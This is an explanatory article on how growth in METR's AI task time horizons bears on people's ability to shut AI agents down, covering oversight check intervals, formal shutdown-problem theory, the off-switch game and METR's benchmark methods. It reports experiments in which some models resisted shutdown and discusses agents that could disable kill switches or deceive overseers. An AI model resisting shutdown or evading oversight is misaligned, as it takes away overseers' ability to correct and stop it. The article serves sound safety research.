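# What growth in AI task time horizons shows about when the ability to shut AI systems down becomes critical

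## What a task time horizon is, and how it is linked to shutting AI systems down

A task time horizon measures how long a task an AI agent can complete, based on the time a human expert would need for it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the measure in March 2025 and found that the time horizons of the best agents had grown exponentially for six years. People who study the risks of AI have since used that growth as evidence about how soon humans will need a dependable way to shut AI systems down.

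An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools, such as a command line, that takes many steps towards a goal on its own, whereas a chatbot answers a question and then waits for the next one. For example, an agent that receives a bug report can read the code, edit it, run the tests and start over if they fail, without anyone having to approve each step. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) draws a similar distinction between agents, which pursue goals by acting, and systems that only answer, prepare information or ask permission as they go.

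### The measure

METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, defines an AI agent's time horizon as the task length at which a curve fitted to the agent's results predicts a given success rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long a human expert takes to do the task. An agent with a 50% time horizon of two hours should complete about half of the tasks in METR's suite that take an expert two hours, more of the shorter ones and fewer of the longer ones.

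A 50% success rate can combine tasks a model always completes with tasks it always fails. GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, succeeded every time on roughly a third of the tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and three hours. It failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Anyone deciding whether to leave such an agent alone with a new task would want to know which group the task belongs to, but can't tell from the time horizon.

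METR also restricts what counts as a long task. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems still count as one-hour tasks, because many people could divide them up. A typical multi-hour task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a fault that makes sense only in light of the previous ones. A task's length is the time it takes a skilled professional who is new to the project, so someone who already knew the project would often be quicker. Most of the tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR expects time horizons in other kinds of work to differ widely.

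### Stopping a system in time

Shutdown controllability is people's ability to stop an AI system, including any copies, in time to prevent serious harm. In *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI agents, uses OpenAI's word "interruptibility" for the narrower ability to turn an agent off. The definition of shutdown controllability includes copies because switching off one machine doesn't stop another that is running the same model. Palisade's *Help keep AI under human control* treats the ability to spread autonomously as a threshold beyond which a model becomes much harder to shut down.

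Shutting a system down "in time", as the definition requires, takes effective human oversight as well as an off switch. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a human reviewer needs usable evidence, time to assess it, authority to intervene and some means of changing the outcome, and without these the reviewer's approval is largely a formality. A company with a working off switch can still lack usable evidence if nobody sees anything wrong until the damage is done.

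The ability to shut AI systems down is meant to prevent loss of control. Center for Humane Technology's *Why Loss of Control Is Not Science Fiction* describes this as a situation in which an AI system no longer follows human direction or oversight and people have no dependable way to regain control. The outcome can be local and reversible, or systemic and irreversible. Arguments from time horizons are mostly about the irreversible cases.

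### The argument from time horizons to a date

When METR first published the trend in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, it said that if growth continued to the end of the decade, AI systems would carry out month-long projects autonomously, with "enormous stakes" for both benefits and risks. Palisade made the link to shutdown explicit in July 2025 in *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*. It judged the models of the time relatively easy to control because they could not create and execute long-term plans, citing their poor performance against human experts on AI research tasks longer than about an hour. It expected a risk of irreversible loss of control once agents could both replicate themselves and carry out such plans.

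The trend has also reached people who make policy. Palisade Research has introduced policymakers in Washington to METR's trend lines, and the Substack writer foxphilip, in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, calls the chart a key reference for the International AI Safety Report, a large synthesis of research on AI capabilities and risks. Written out as premises, the argument runs:

1. The time horizons of AI agents grow exponentially.
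2. An agent that can do longer tasks can do more that matters between one human check and the next.
3. The time humans need to intervene does not shrink at the same rate.
4. So there is a date after which a failure to stop a system could be irreversible.

METR originally reported that the best available agent's time horizon doubled around every seven months (its doubling time). METR's most recent assessment, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. The main evidence for premise 1 is the benchmark series from 2019 to late 2026 and the re-analyses of it. Results on messy tasks and in other kinds of work matter too, since exponential growth on tidy software tasks may not carry over to everywhere an agent could do damage.

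Premise 2, on what happens between checks, has some support in writing on oversight. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) holds that humans cannot approve each action once agents execute longer and more complex chains of them. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 examines AI capabilities, risks, and safeguards* summarizes that report as making a similar point, that autonomy makes failures harder to interrupt before they cause harm. But both statements concern agents already left to work alone, and a programmer may interrupt an agent every ten minutes even if it can complete a 16-hour task. Records of how long agents in real use work without human help therefore test this premise more directly than any benchmark does, and the results on messy tasks indicate how much of the unsupervised work would succeed.

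Time horizon research has least to offer on premise 3, the claim about human intervention time. METR's suite had no tasks involving repeated interaction with a human, as one of the original paper's main authors acknowledged in a METR note on the method's limits (2026). Support for the premise comes mostly from reasoning about speed. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed* sets out the worry that events could move too fast for people to notice problems and respond before they grow. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) likewise finds oversight hard to ensure when agents work at superhuman speed and scale, particularly when several interact. Neither gives a figure for how quickly people react. Incidents in which someone had to stop software acting on its own are a better source, and they may show intervention times falling where automatic cut-offs do part of the job.

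The other three premises are not enough to support the date in premise 4. Together they establish that agents' capabilities are outgrowing human reactions, but a date also requires a time horizon at which an agent could do irreversible harm before anyone stops it. The trend is appealing partly because dates read from it look robust to measurement error. METR calculated that even a tenfold error in its measurements would move the arrival of a given time horizon by only about two years, because a factor of ten is 3.3 doublings, which take 23 months at seven months each. This calculation applies to the date at which agents reach, say, a one-month time horizon, and does not show that agents become dangerous at one month.

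How soon an agent could do lasting harm also depends on what it can access. An agent with a one-hour time horizon and control of a payment system could do such harm sooner than an agent with a one-month time horizon in an isolated test environment. The critical date, if there is one, is therefore likely to differ between deployments. Theoretical work on long-range planning, records of incidents, and the risk thresholds and forecasts that companies and researchers have published are all relevant to when these dates might be.

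Some warnings about control do not depend on task length. In Telkom University's *Large language models are improving exponentially* (2025), a repost of an IEEE Spectrum article, METR's Megan Kinniment says that intense acceleration could make things "meaningfully more difficult to control" even without explosive growth. Kinniment was talking about AI systems that help to improve AI systems. Her warning is about the pace of development, and it would hold even if every agent worked in short, closely watched sessions.

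### Four quantities that are easily confused

METR's page describes the time horizon as a measure of how difficult a task is, not how long an agent can act autonomously or how long an AI spends on the task. METR's January 2026 note describes it as the amount of serial human labour, meaning work whose steps have to follow one another, that an AI can replace with a 50% success rate. According to the same note, a time horizon of a given length does not mean people can delegate all shorter tasks, since some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more.

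The argument about shutdown involves three other quantities, all measured in clock time. Running time is how long an agent spends working. The check interval is how long the agent goes between checks by a person. Intervention time is how long people need to notice a problem, decide to act and stop the agent. A developer can lengthen an agent's time horizon by training a better model, while running time also depends on the hardware and the service that runs the agent. Whoever deploys the agent chooses the check interval, and intervention time depends on staffing, authority and the tools for stopping the agent.

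A time horizon can't be converted into a running time at a fixed rate. According to METR, agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions. They look up less and often write in one attempt what a person would write in several. METR does not publish exact running times because these vary greatly with the provider and the setup. This comparison also leaves out failed runs, which can matter most for safety. A failing agent might give up early or go on for much longer.

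Suppose, using invented numbers, that an agent has a time horizon of 16 hours and is given a task that would take a human expert 16 hours. If it works five times faster than the expert, it finishes in 3.2 hours. A supervisor who starts the agent and then checks on it every four hours sees only the finished result. With hourly checks, the supervisor would see the same agent working on the same task three times before it finished, at one, two and three hours.

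| Task length (human time) | Speed relative to a human | Check interval | Running time | Checks before the agent finishes | Most work done unseen (human time) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours | 5 times | 4 hours | 3.2 hours | 0 | 16 hours |
| 16 hours | 5 times | 1 hour | 3.2 hours | 3 | 5 hours |
| 32 hours | 5 times | 4 hours | 6.4 hours | 1 | 20 hours |
| 16 hours | 10 times | 1 hour | 1.6 hours | 1 | 10 hours |

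The amount of work an agent does between checks equals its speed multiplied by the check interval, up to the length of the whole task. For an agent working at five times human speed and checked every four hours, doubling the task from 16 to 32 hours of human work raises the unseen work only from 16 to 20 hours, because the longer task no longer fits between two checks. Lengthening the task further does not increase the work done between any two checks. Doubling the agent's speed with hourly checks, however, doubles the unseen work. Premise 2 is therefore weaker than it looks if "more" means only a greater volume of work. It is stronger if "more" refers to what the work achieves, because an agent with a 16-hour time horizon completes a 16-hour task only about half the time, and an agent with a longer time horizon would complete it more often.

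Whether a check falls within the run also depends on when the agent starts. If the supervisor checks every four hours on a fixed schedule and the agent starts at a random moment, a check falls within the 3.2-hour run four times out of five. Seeing the finished result is a poor substitute for watching the run. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people cannot reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing outputs alone, and that some errors have already had harmful or irreversible consequences by the time of the review.

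The natural remedy is to check more often, but *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) notes that excessive oversight reduces the efficiency that made delegation attractive, and that the quality of review can fall when approval requests become too frequent or rushed. What the person reviews also matters. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) gives the example of a user who approves a high-level plan and so has no chance of catching a mistake in the details of a single command. If a person only glances at a progress summary every hour, the effective check interval could be much longer than an hour.

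Checks also need not be scheduled by time. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends human decisions at defined intervention points, chosen by how risky, reversible and sensitive an action is. For example, an agent that needs approval to delete a database has to pause at that point, however long the task is. The document would also let operators relax approval requirements for agents that prove reliable. This is one way growing time horizons could still lengthen the intervals between checks, since people may choose to let better agents do more without approval.

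Better agents may also leave their supervisors with harder problems. According to METR's January note, an AI that needs half as many human interventions will probably fail in more complex ways, so each intervention will take more labour. The note makes this point about productivity, but the same effect would also make interventions take longer when a complex failure is dangerous.

Suppose people check the agent in the example every hour and need 30 minutes from the start of a check to recognise a problem and stop the agent. A harmful step taken just after one check can then have consequences for an hour and a half before the agent stops. In that time, the agent does work that would take a person seven and a half hours. Whether that is soon enough depends on how quickly the harm becomes permanent. If checks are frequent, a half-hour response is ample for a mistake that takes a day to spread,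 but it does not help with a payment that nobody can recall. *Regulating AI Agents* expresses doubt that emergency kill switches and rollbacks, which restore a system to an earlier state, will always work on agents that take irreversible actions.

The half hour also assumes that the agent does nothing to prolong it. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) raises the possibility that agents whose objectives differ from those of humans could disable kill switches, deceive people or resist intervention. Intervention time would then depend partly on the agent's goals and on how far into the future it values outcomes, neither of which a time horizon measures.

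## Theoretical reasons why longer planning could make an AI system harder to stop

An agent has nothing to lose from a shutdown if its goals give no weight to anything that happens afterwards. Much of the theory about shutdown therefore depends on an agent's planning horizon, which is how far ahead its goals give weight to outcomes. *Agent Design Space*, a section of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, gives the example of a dog that comes when called because a reward will follow soon. A dog probably does nothing for a reward several months away, whereas people work hard this year to get a holiday the next. A planning horizon describes an agent's motives, so it differs from METR's time horizon, which measures skill.

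### How the planning horizon can decide whether an agent resists

Suppose people tell an agent to shut down. It earns 1 if it accepts. If it resists, it pays 0.5 straight away and then earns 0.1 at every later step, without end. The agent's discount factor, g, sets how much later rewards count. A reward one step away counts for g times its face value, a reward two steps away for g², and so on. All the later rewards together are worth:

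0.1(g + g² + g³ + …) = 0.1g/(1 − g)

The agent resists when this sum, minus the 0.5 it loses by resisting, is more than the 1 it would get by accepting. So 0.1g/(1 − g) has to exceed 1.5, which happens when g is above 0.9375.

| Discount factor g | Value of all later rewards | Value of resisting at a cost of 0.5 | Choice | Most the agent would pay to resist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.9 | 0.4 | Accepts | Nothing |
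| 0.9375 | 1.5 | 1.0 | Indifferent | 0.5 |
| 0.95 | 1.9 | 1.4 | Resists | 0.9 |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 9.4 | Resists | 8.9 |

All four agents have the same abilities and face the same choice, so the difference comes only from their planning horizons, which METR's metric does not measure.

Converting the threshold to a length of time also requires knowing how long each step lasts. By a common rule of thumb, the planning horizon is 1/(1 − g) steps, or 16 steps at the threshold. Those steps could take one agent 16 minutes and another 16 days.

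Skill still matters, because it changes the payoffs. If a more capable agent could earn 0.2 per step instead of 0.1, it would resist at any g above about 0.88. If resistance worked only half the time and earned nothing when it failed, the threshold would rise to about 0.97, then fall again as the agent got better at resisting. A longer time horizon could therefore lead an agent to resist even if its planning horizon stayed the same.

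### Attempts to remove the incentive

One remedy is to reward the agent more for accepting, and raising that reward from 1 to 10 in the example lifts the threshold to about 0.99. But Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) showed in *Corrigibility* that a large reward can create the opposite problem. They call an AI system corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it, despite the usual incentives to resist. A corrigible system lets its programmers change it or turn it off and doesn't deceive them. It also tends to repair broken safety measures, or at least report them, and it stays correctable as it modifies itself and makes any new systems it builds correctable too.

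Soares and colleagues studied a simplified case with a shutdown button. The agent acts once, the programmers either press the button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. It maximises one score if they leave the button alone and another if they press it. Soares and colleagues proved that the agent will accept a loss to make a press less likely if the score for shutting down is too low, and to make a press more likely if that score is too high. In the second case, an agent that could not reach the button itself might do harm on purpose so that people would press it.

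They also examined a way to balance the two scores exactly, so that the agent expects the same value whether or not anyone presses the button. This removes its incentive to influence the odds of a press, but the agent then behaves as if nobody will ever press the button, so it will not spend anything to make sure the software it writes obeys shutdown commands. If it is automating heavy machinery on a building site, for example, it will leave out the stop function whenever including one costs even slightly more. Long projects give an agent more occasions to write such software, so the length of the task could matter even without a long planning horizon.

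The balanced scores can also make an agent bring about its own shutdown. Suppose the agent gets 10 if a fair coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so just watching the toss is worth 5 on average. If the agent builds a device that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads, which is worth 10. Balancing gives the pressed case the same value, so the agent values the whole plan at 10 and prefers it to watching. Soares and colleagues concluded that nobody yet had a solution that met all their requirements.

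Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, extended these results to a wider class of agents and examined the role of patience. Thornley wants an agent that shuts down when someone presses the button, does not try to cause or prevent a press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Under one of Thornley's theorems, agents patient enough to be useful will accept losses early on to influence whether anyone presses the button later, and more patient agents will accept larger losses. The last column of the table shows the same pattern, with the agent with a discount factor of 0.99 willing to give up almost ten times as much to resist as the agent at 0.95.

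One response is to train agents to have no preference about how long they run. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, describes work by Carissa Cullen and colleagues, who trained agents to collect coins in small grid worlds where pressing a button makes the run longer. They rewarded agents for collecting as many coins as possible in the time available and for choosing at random between short and long runs, and the agents learned to do both almost perfectly. Thorstad objects that these agents also give up coins they could have collected in longer runs, and that this loss has no upper limit if longer runs offer enough coins. An agent indifferent to interruption might therefore be a poor choice for work whose value comes at the end.

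### Whether most goals favour avoiding shutdown

The discount example assumes that the agent gets more reward by staying on. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) examines how often that would be true if the agent's goals were unknown. It models the world as a finite set of states, each with a reward, and assumes that the agent always acts optimally. It then takes a set of rewards and considers every way of rearranging them across the states. A claim holds for "most" reward functions, as the paper defines the term, if at least as many rearrangements support it as oppose it.

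For example, suppose an agent can settle in any of four states, one of which is shutdown, and the states carry rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in some order. An agent that cares only about its long-run average reward goes to the state with the 4. Six of the 24 possible arrangements put the 4 on shutdown, so the agent avoids shutdown in the other 18, or three quarters of the cases. With thousands of other states to settle in, as in the video game Pac-Man, the share would be far higher. Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and by that definition an agent usually has more power if it stays on than if it shuts down.

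The shutdown result depends on the planning horizon. Turner and colleagues proved it for agents that do not discount the future (g = 1), and only conjectured that it extends to agents with g close to 1. They also describe a small world in which one route leads to more options than another. An agent at the other extreme, which values only the next state, is equally likely to prefer either route when rewards are random, because the extra options come after that state.

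Several of Turner and colleagues' assumptions do not match real AI systems. They acknowledge that agents in complex environments rarely learn optimal behaviour and that most real tasks hide part of the situation from the agent. Developers also choose rewards deliberately, so counting possible reward arrangements does not give the probability that a given agent will resist shutdown. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) likewise argues that we can infer little about how an agent will behave from what is true of most rearrangements of its values.

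Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar tried to connect the mathematics to training. In Thorstad's account, they assume that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that fits its training. In an unfamiliar situation, if the agent discounts future rewards little enough, every function that favours shutdown has an equally likely counterpart that favours staying on. Thorstad rejects the assumption because training does carry over to new situations. He argues that a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is also unlikely to steal an albino one. This seems right for familiar kinds of choice, but it doesn't show how well training carries over to shutdown requests unlike anything in the training data.

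Cohen, Kolt and colleagues base a policy proposal on arguments of this kind in *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (*Science*, 2024). They are concerned with "long-term planning agents", especially those that plan over a long time horizon far more effectively than humans. "Time horizon" here means planning horizon, not METR's measure. If developers tell such an agent to maximise its reward and people may later withhold that reward, the agent has a strong incentive to remove people's control over the reward when it gets the opportunity. Cohen and colleagues doubt that testing would reveal this tendency in sufficiently capable agents, so they propose that governments forbid developers to build them and strictly control the resources needed to do so.

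Regulators would need a way to tell which agents such a rule covers. METR's measurements could help show how well an agent can do long tasks, but regulators would need other evidence of how far into the future its goals extend.

### When an agent would let a person switch it off

All of these arguments assume that the agent's goals are settled. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies an agent that wants what a person wants but is unsure what that is. The agent can act at once, bypassing the person, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the agent off.

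Suppose the robot thinks its action has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to the person and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. Waiting for the person to decide is worth 6 on average if the person always stops the action when it would do harm and allows it otherwise. The robot therefore gains 4 by leaving the switch alone rather than acting at once.

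Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a robot in this game never loses by waiting if the person is perfectly rational, and that it strictly gains if it thinks the action could be either good or bad. A robot that is certain what the person wants will wait only if the person never makes a mistake. When the robot is uncertain and the person sometimes makes mistakes, whether it should wait depends on how its uncertainty compares with the person's error rate. The robot in the example should wait as long as the person chooses wrongly less than 40% of the time. If it were 95% sure that the action was good, it should wait only if the person's error rate was below 5%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the child an off switch.

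For a robot whose uncertainty follows a normal distribution, they express the incentive to wait as the difference between two terms. The first grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely the person's decisions track what is good for them. The second is the expected loss if the person pressed the switch for reasons unrelated to the action's value. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) later extended the analysis to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and showed that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

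Developers can't simply make a robot as uncertain as possible about what people want, because that would also make it less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this loss of usefulness grows when the robot has more actions to choose from.

The game consists of a single decision, so it has no planning horizon. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn what it needs to know and then decide for itself. Waiting also has no downside in the game. If waiting reduced utility by more than 4 in the example, the robot would do better to act at once. Slow human responses could therefore weaken an agent's reason to defer, even when its goals match people's. The loss would grow with the agent's speed, because a faster agent gives up more work during the same half-hour wait.

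### Long tasks without long-term goals

Before METR's metric, *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (Ngo, 2023) proposed grading AI by the length of tasks. It defined a "t-AGI" (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence) as a system that beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts have time t. A one-second AGI would recognise objects and answer trivia questions, a one-hour AGI would sit exams and write short articles, and a one-month AGI would found a startup or supervise a large project. Ngo judged the systems of 2023 to be one-second AGIs and close to one-minute AGIs.

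METR's March 2025 post links to Ngo's, and both grade AI by how long humans take on tasks, but Ngo's standard is much harder to meet. A system has a one-hour METR time horizon if it completes half of the one-hour tasks in a mostly technical suite, while a one-hour AGI would have to outperform most experts across most kinds of thinking. Neither standard requires the system to have goals that outlast the task, so a system could supervise a project for a month and still stop as soon as its client asked.

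Trained models also need not be reward maximisers. Developers use rewards to adjust a model during training, but the finished model may follow instructions or habits that earned reward without pursuing reward itself. Thorstad adds that even a model with goals may have many of them, including respect for what people want. Such a model might prefer to keep working only until somebody asks it to stop. The request could also change what the model expects to happen if it continues, because it is evidence that something may be wrong. Thornley's proof assumes that an agent does not care, for its own sake, whether it has tampered with the shutdown button, but Thorstad argues that an agent that respects people's wishes would care once they had asked it to shut down.

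In the best-known experiments on the question, Palisade Research gave models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Some models resisted the shutdown. In 2025, Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examined whether this came from a drive to survive or from unclear instructions, since the models had been told both to finish the problems and to accept a shutdown that would stop them from finishing.

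The researchers ran a similar test on Gemini 2.5 Pro and counted any response other than immediately asking for the next problem as non-compliance, even a harmless one. Gemini complied in 7% of 1,000 runs with no advance instruction about shutdown, and in 84% when the instructions told it to comply. When the instructions said that shutdown took priority over everything else and that the model should keep asking for problems, it complied every time. It still did so when the researchers told it they would wipe it and replace it with a newer model. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also showed no resistance in 500 runs under the clarified instructions. All three models complied fully when the shutdown came after they had finished the problems.

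These results are evidence against a strong survival drive in those models, but they do not show that clear instructions always work. Thorstad reports that in Palisade's follow-up, Grok 4 still resisted shutdown in 2% of runs after being told to put shutdown above any other instruction. Google DeepMind's wording worked better than Palisade's, but it also included clearer directions for complying, so the stated priority may not account for the whole improvement. Even with no failures in 1,000 runs, the true failure rate could be as high as about 0.3%, which might matter for a system that runs millions of times.

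Google DeepMind acknowledges that resistance could return in a modified test and that its results don't rule out a mild preference for self-preservation. The models may also have suspected they were being tested. In a third of the runs where Gemini had no advance instructions and failed to comply, it wrote in its reasoning that the shutdown message might be part of the challenge. The tasks were also short, so the study could not show how a model would behave if shutdown threatened weeks of unfinished work.

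### Whether training on long tasks lengthens planning horizons

One commenter on Google DeepMind's study argued that the models had recognised shutdown as an obstacle to their goal but gave priority to explicit instructions. The commenter expected such reasoning to grow stronger as developers use more reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful behaviour) on long tasks. One of the study's researchers replied that the results fit a narrower explanation, in which a model avoids shutdown only because it would interrupt the current task. The researcher did not rule out a more general tendency to avoid shutdown, but no longer saw this experiment as evidence for one.

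Training on long tasks could make an AI system harder to stop because of how later rewards are discounted. If a reward arrives only after 100 steps, a discount factor of 0.9 reduces it to less than 0.00003 of its full value, whereas a factor of 0.99 leaves about 0.37. Developers who train agents on such tasks with discounted rewards therefore have to give distant results substantial weight. The agent may not come to value later results in the same way, but training would favour agents that act as though those results matter.

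Even then, an agent might care about nothing beyond the end of its task. Suppose the agent in the original example doesn't discount at all, but earns 0.1 per step only until the task is finished. It resists if more than 15 steps remain. Resisting is worth 0.5 with ten steps left, and the agent accepts shutdown, but with 20 left it is worth 1.5 and the agent resists. Longer tasks could thus give an agent a reason to resist even if it has no open-ended goal, although this reason would disappear once the task was finished.

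People disagree about how much training on long tasks developers need. Ngo pointed out that such training takes more computing power and more calendar time, which limits how much data developers can gather. A commenter on Ngo's post expected that training mostly on shorter tasks, with a little extra on longer ones, would be enough. If so, time horizons could grow quickly even if AI systems received little of the training most likely to favour long-term goals. If long tasks require extensive training of their own, growth in time horizons would be better evidence that planning horizons are growing too.

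## The benchmark measurements from 2019 to late 2026

METR has measured the growth of time horizons with three successive task suites: TH1 in March 2025, TH1.1 in January 2026 and TH2 in November 2026. It found exponential growth with all three. Its estimate of the doubling time fell from about seven months with TH1 to 3.6 months with TH2. Measuring the best agents became harder because METR ran short of tasks that those agents could not do.

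### How METR measures a time horizon

For TH1, METR began by putting together 170 tasks from three collections. It took 97 from HCAST, a set of problems in cybersecurity, machine learning, software engineering and general reasoning that take people between a minute and about 30 hours. Seven came from RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research problems meant to take an expert about eight hours each. METR wrote the other 66, called "software atomic actions" (SWAA), because it needed very short tasks to measure models from before 2023. Each is a single step that takes a person between one and 30 seconds.

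One three-second task is to identify which of four files is a shell script. A nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation. A task of just under an hour is to work out the rules for converting data from one format to another from examples, then write a script that does the conversion. An eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run about 30 times faster while keeping all its functions.

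Software scores every task. Where partial scores are possible, METR sets a threshold for success. It also groups similar tasks into families and gives each task in a large family less weight, since an agent that can make a three-by-three crossword can probably make a five-by-five one too. METR keeps most of the tasks private so that developers do not train models on them, even by accident.

METR next times people on the tasks. It hires professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the agents, and asks them to work as fast as they can. For TH1, it used more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours. People succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts at the SWAA tasks, but in only 286 of 558 attempts at the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks.

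METR sets the length of a task as the geometric mean of the times people took to complete it successfully, which is the nth root of the product of n times. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long, while the ordinary average would be two and a half. A very slow attempt has less effect on the geometric mean than on the ordinary average. ErnestScribbler (2026) points out in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that this method ignores failed attempts. If METR has no reliable human time for a task, it uses an expert's estimate or the time somebody took while testing the task for quality.

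A task's measured length depends heavily on who is timed doing it. When METR tried the method on problems from its own software projects, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. If an agent can do a task that takes a contractor two hours, it might be doing what a maintainer does in less than half an hour.

METR then connects the AI model to a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools and manages its steps. It adjusts this setup on a small set of practice tasks before the real test. In the real test, the agent attempts each task six times, within limits on time and the amount of text it processes. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag runs in which the agent may have cheated. Several people review the flagged runs and change the scores where necessary. The whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks.

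Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to each agent's results. The formula for the probability of success is:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a human needs for the task, h is the agent's 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The same formula is often written as σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), so success depends on the logarithm of task length. When t equals h, the probability of success is one half. Setting the probability to 0.8 and solving for t gives the 80% time horizon, t = h/4^(1/β).

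For example, GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of two hours and 17 minutes on TH1. Its 80% time horizon was 25 minutes, according to *tdko's Shortform*, a series of forum posts (tdo, 2025). Those two figures imply that β is about 0.81, which determines the rest of the curve.

| Human time for the task | GPT-5's predicted success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
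| 8 hours | 26% |
| 16 hours | 17% |

On this curve, every doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by 43%. METR's formula produces a constant percentage drop per doubling for any agent because it assumes that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans take. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) relaxes that assumption.

On the curve, GPT-5's 99% time horizon would be about half a minute. METR does not publish 99% figures because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Such figures would help people decide how closely to watch an agent.

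The 80% time horizons in the TH1 paper were roughly a fifth as long as the 50% ones, but grew at a similar rate. A factor of five is 2.3 doublings, so at seven months per doubling, agents would reach a given task length at 80% reliability about 16 months after they reached it at 50%.

METR calculates a 95% interval for each time horizon by repeatedly drawing random samples from its task families, tasks and runs, and recalculating the time horizon each time. To get a doubling time, it plots the time horizons of the best models against their release dates on a logarithmic scale and fits a straight line.

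### TH1 and the seven-month doubling time

The TH1 paper covered 13 models released between 2019 and early 2025. The oldest, OpenAI's GPT-2, had a time horizon of two seconds, according to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026). Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the newest, reached about 50 minutes. That is a 1,500-fold increase, or between 10 and 11 doublings, in roughly six years.

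The trend combines very different kinds of tasks. GPT-2's two-second time horizon came from single-step tasks such as picking a file from a list, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet's came mostly from tasks that take an agent many steps. METR therefore repeated the analysis without the very short SWAA tasks. This gave a growth rate for 2023 to 2025 within 11% of the rate for the whole period, so those tasks do not seem to have produced the trend on their own.

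METR also fitted a straight line and a hyperbola, a curve that rises to infinity at a finite date, to the time horizons up to March 2025, but the exponential fitted much better than either. METR thinks time horizons grew mainly because models became more reliable and better at adapting to their mistakes, with help from better reasoning and tool use. The same abilities would let an agent work for longer without a person stepping in.

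The paper noted that growth might have sped up in 2024, but later models stayed close enough to the trend that METR kept describing them as typical. In November 2025, METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 162 minutes, with an interval from 75 to 350 minutes, and called the result on-trend.

### TH1.1 and faster growth since 2023

TH1 had only 14 tasks of eight hours or longer, so it gave METR little information about the strongest agents. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* introduced a suite of 228 tasks, 31 of them at least that long. METR added 73 tasks from HCAST and removed 15. It also revised 53 others, often because their instructions were confusing, their scoring had errors or agents could easily cheat on them. METR also switched from its own testing software to the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect, but this had only a small effect on the results.

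The new suite widened the gap between the measured time horizons of old and new models. The table shows these horizons in minutes, as METR published them in January 2026, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Model | TH1 | TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
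| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon was 54 times as long as GPT-4's on the old suite, TH1, and 91 times as long on TH1.1, although neither model had changed. METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023 therefore fell from 165 days to 131, and its estimate for the period since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89.

The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, or about six and a half months. METR did not retest GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, so it combined their old results with the new ones for later models. The points fitted a straight line slightly less well than before, as one would expect if growth had sped up partway through.

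METR thought the added tasks probably had a somewhat different spread of difficulty from the old ones, which would make the trend depend partly on the choice of tasks. The new doubling time falls within the interval for the old one, but that interval describes how far the estimate might move with an entirely new set of tasks, and 155 of the 228 tasks in TH1.1 came from TH1. A shift of this size between suites that share so many tasks suggests that a difference of a few weeks in the doubling time means little.

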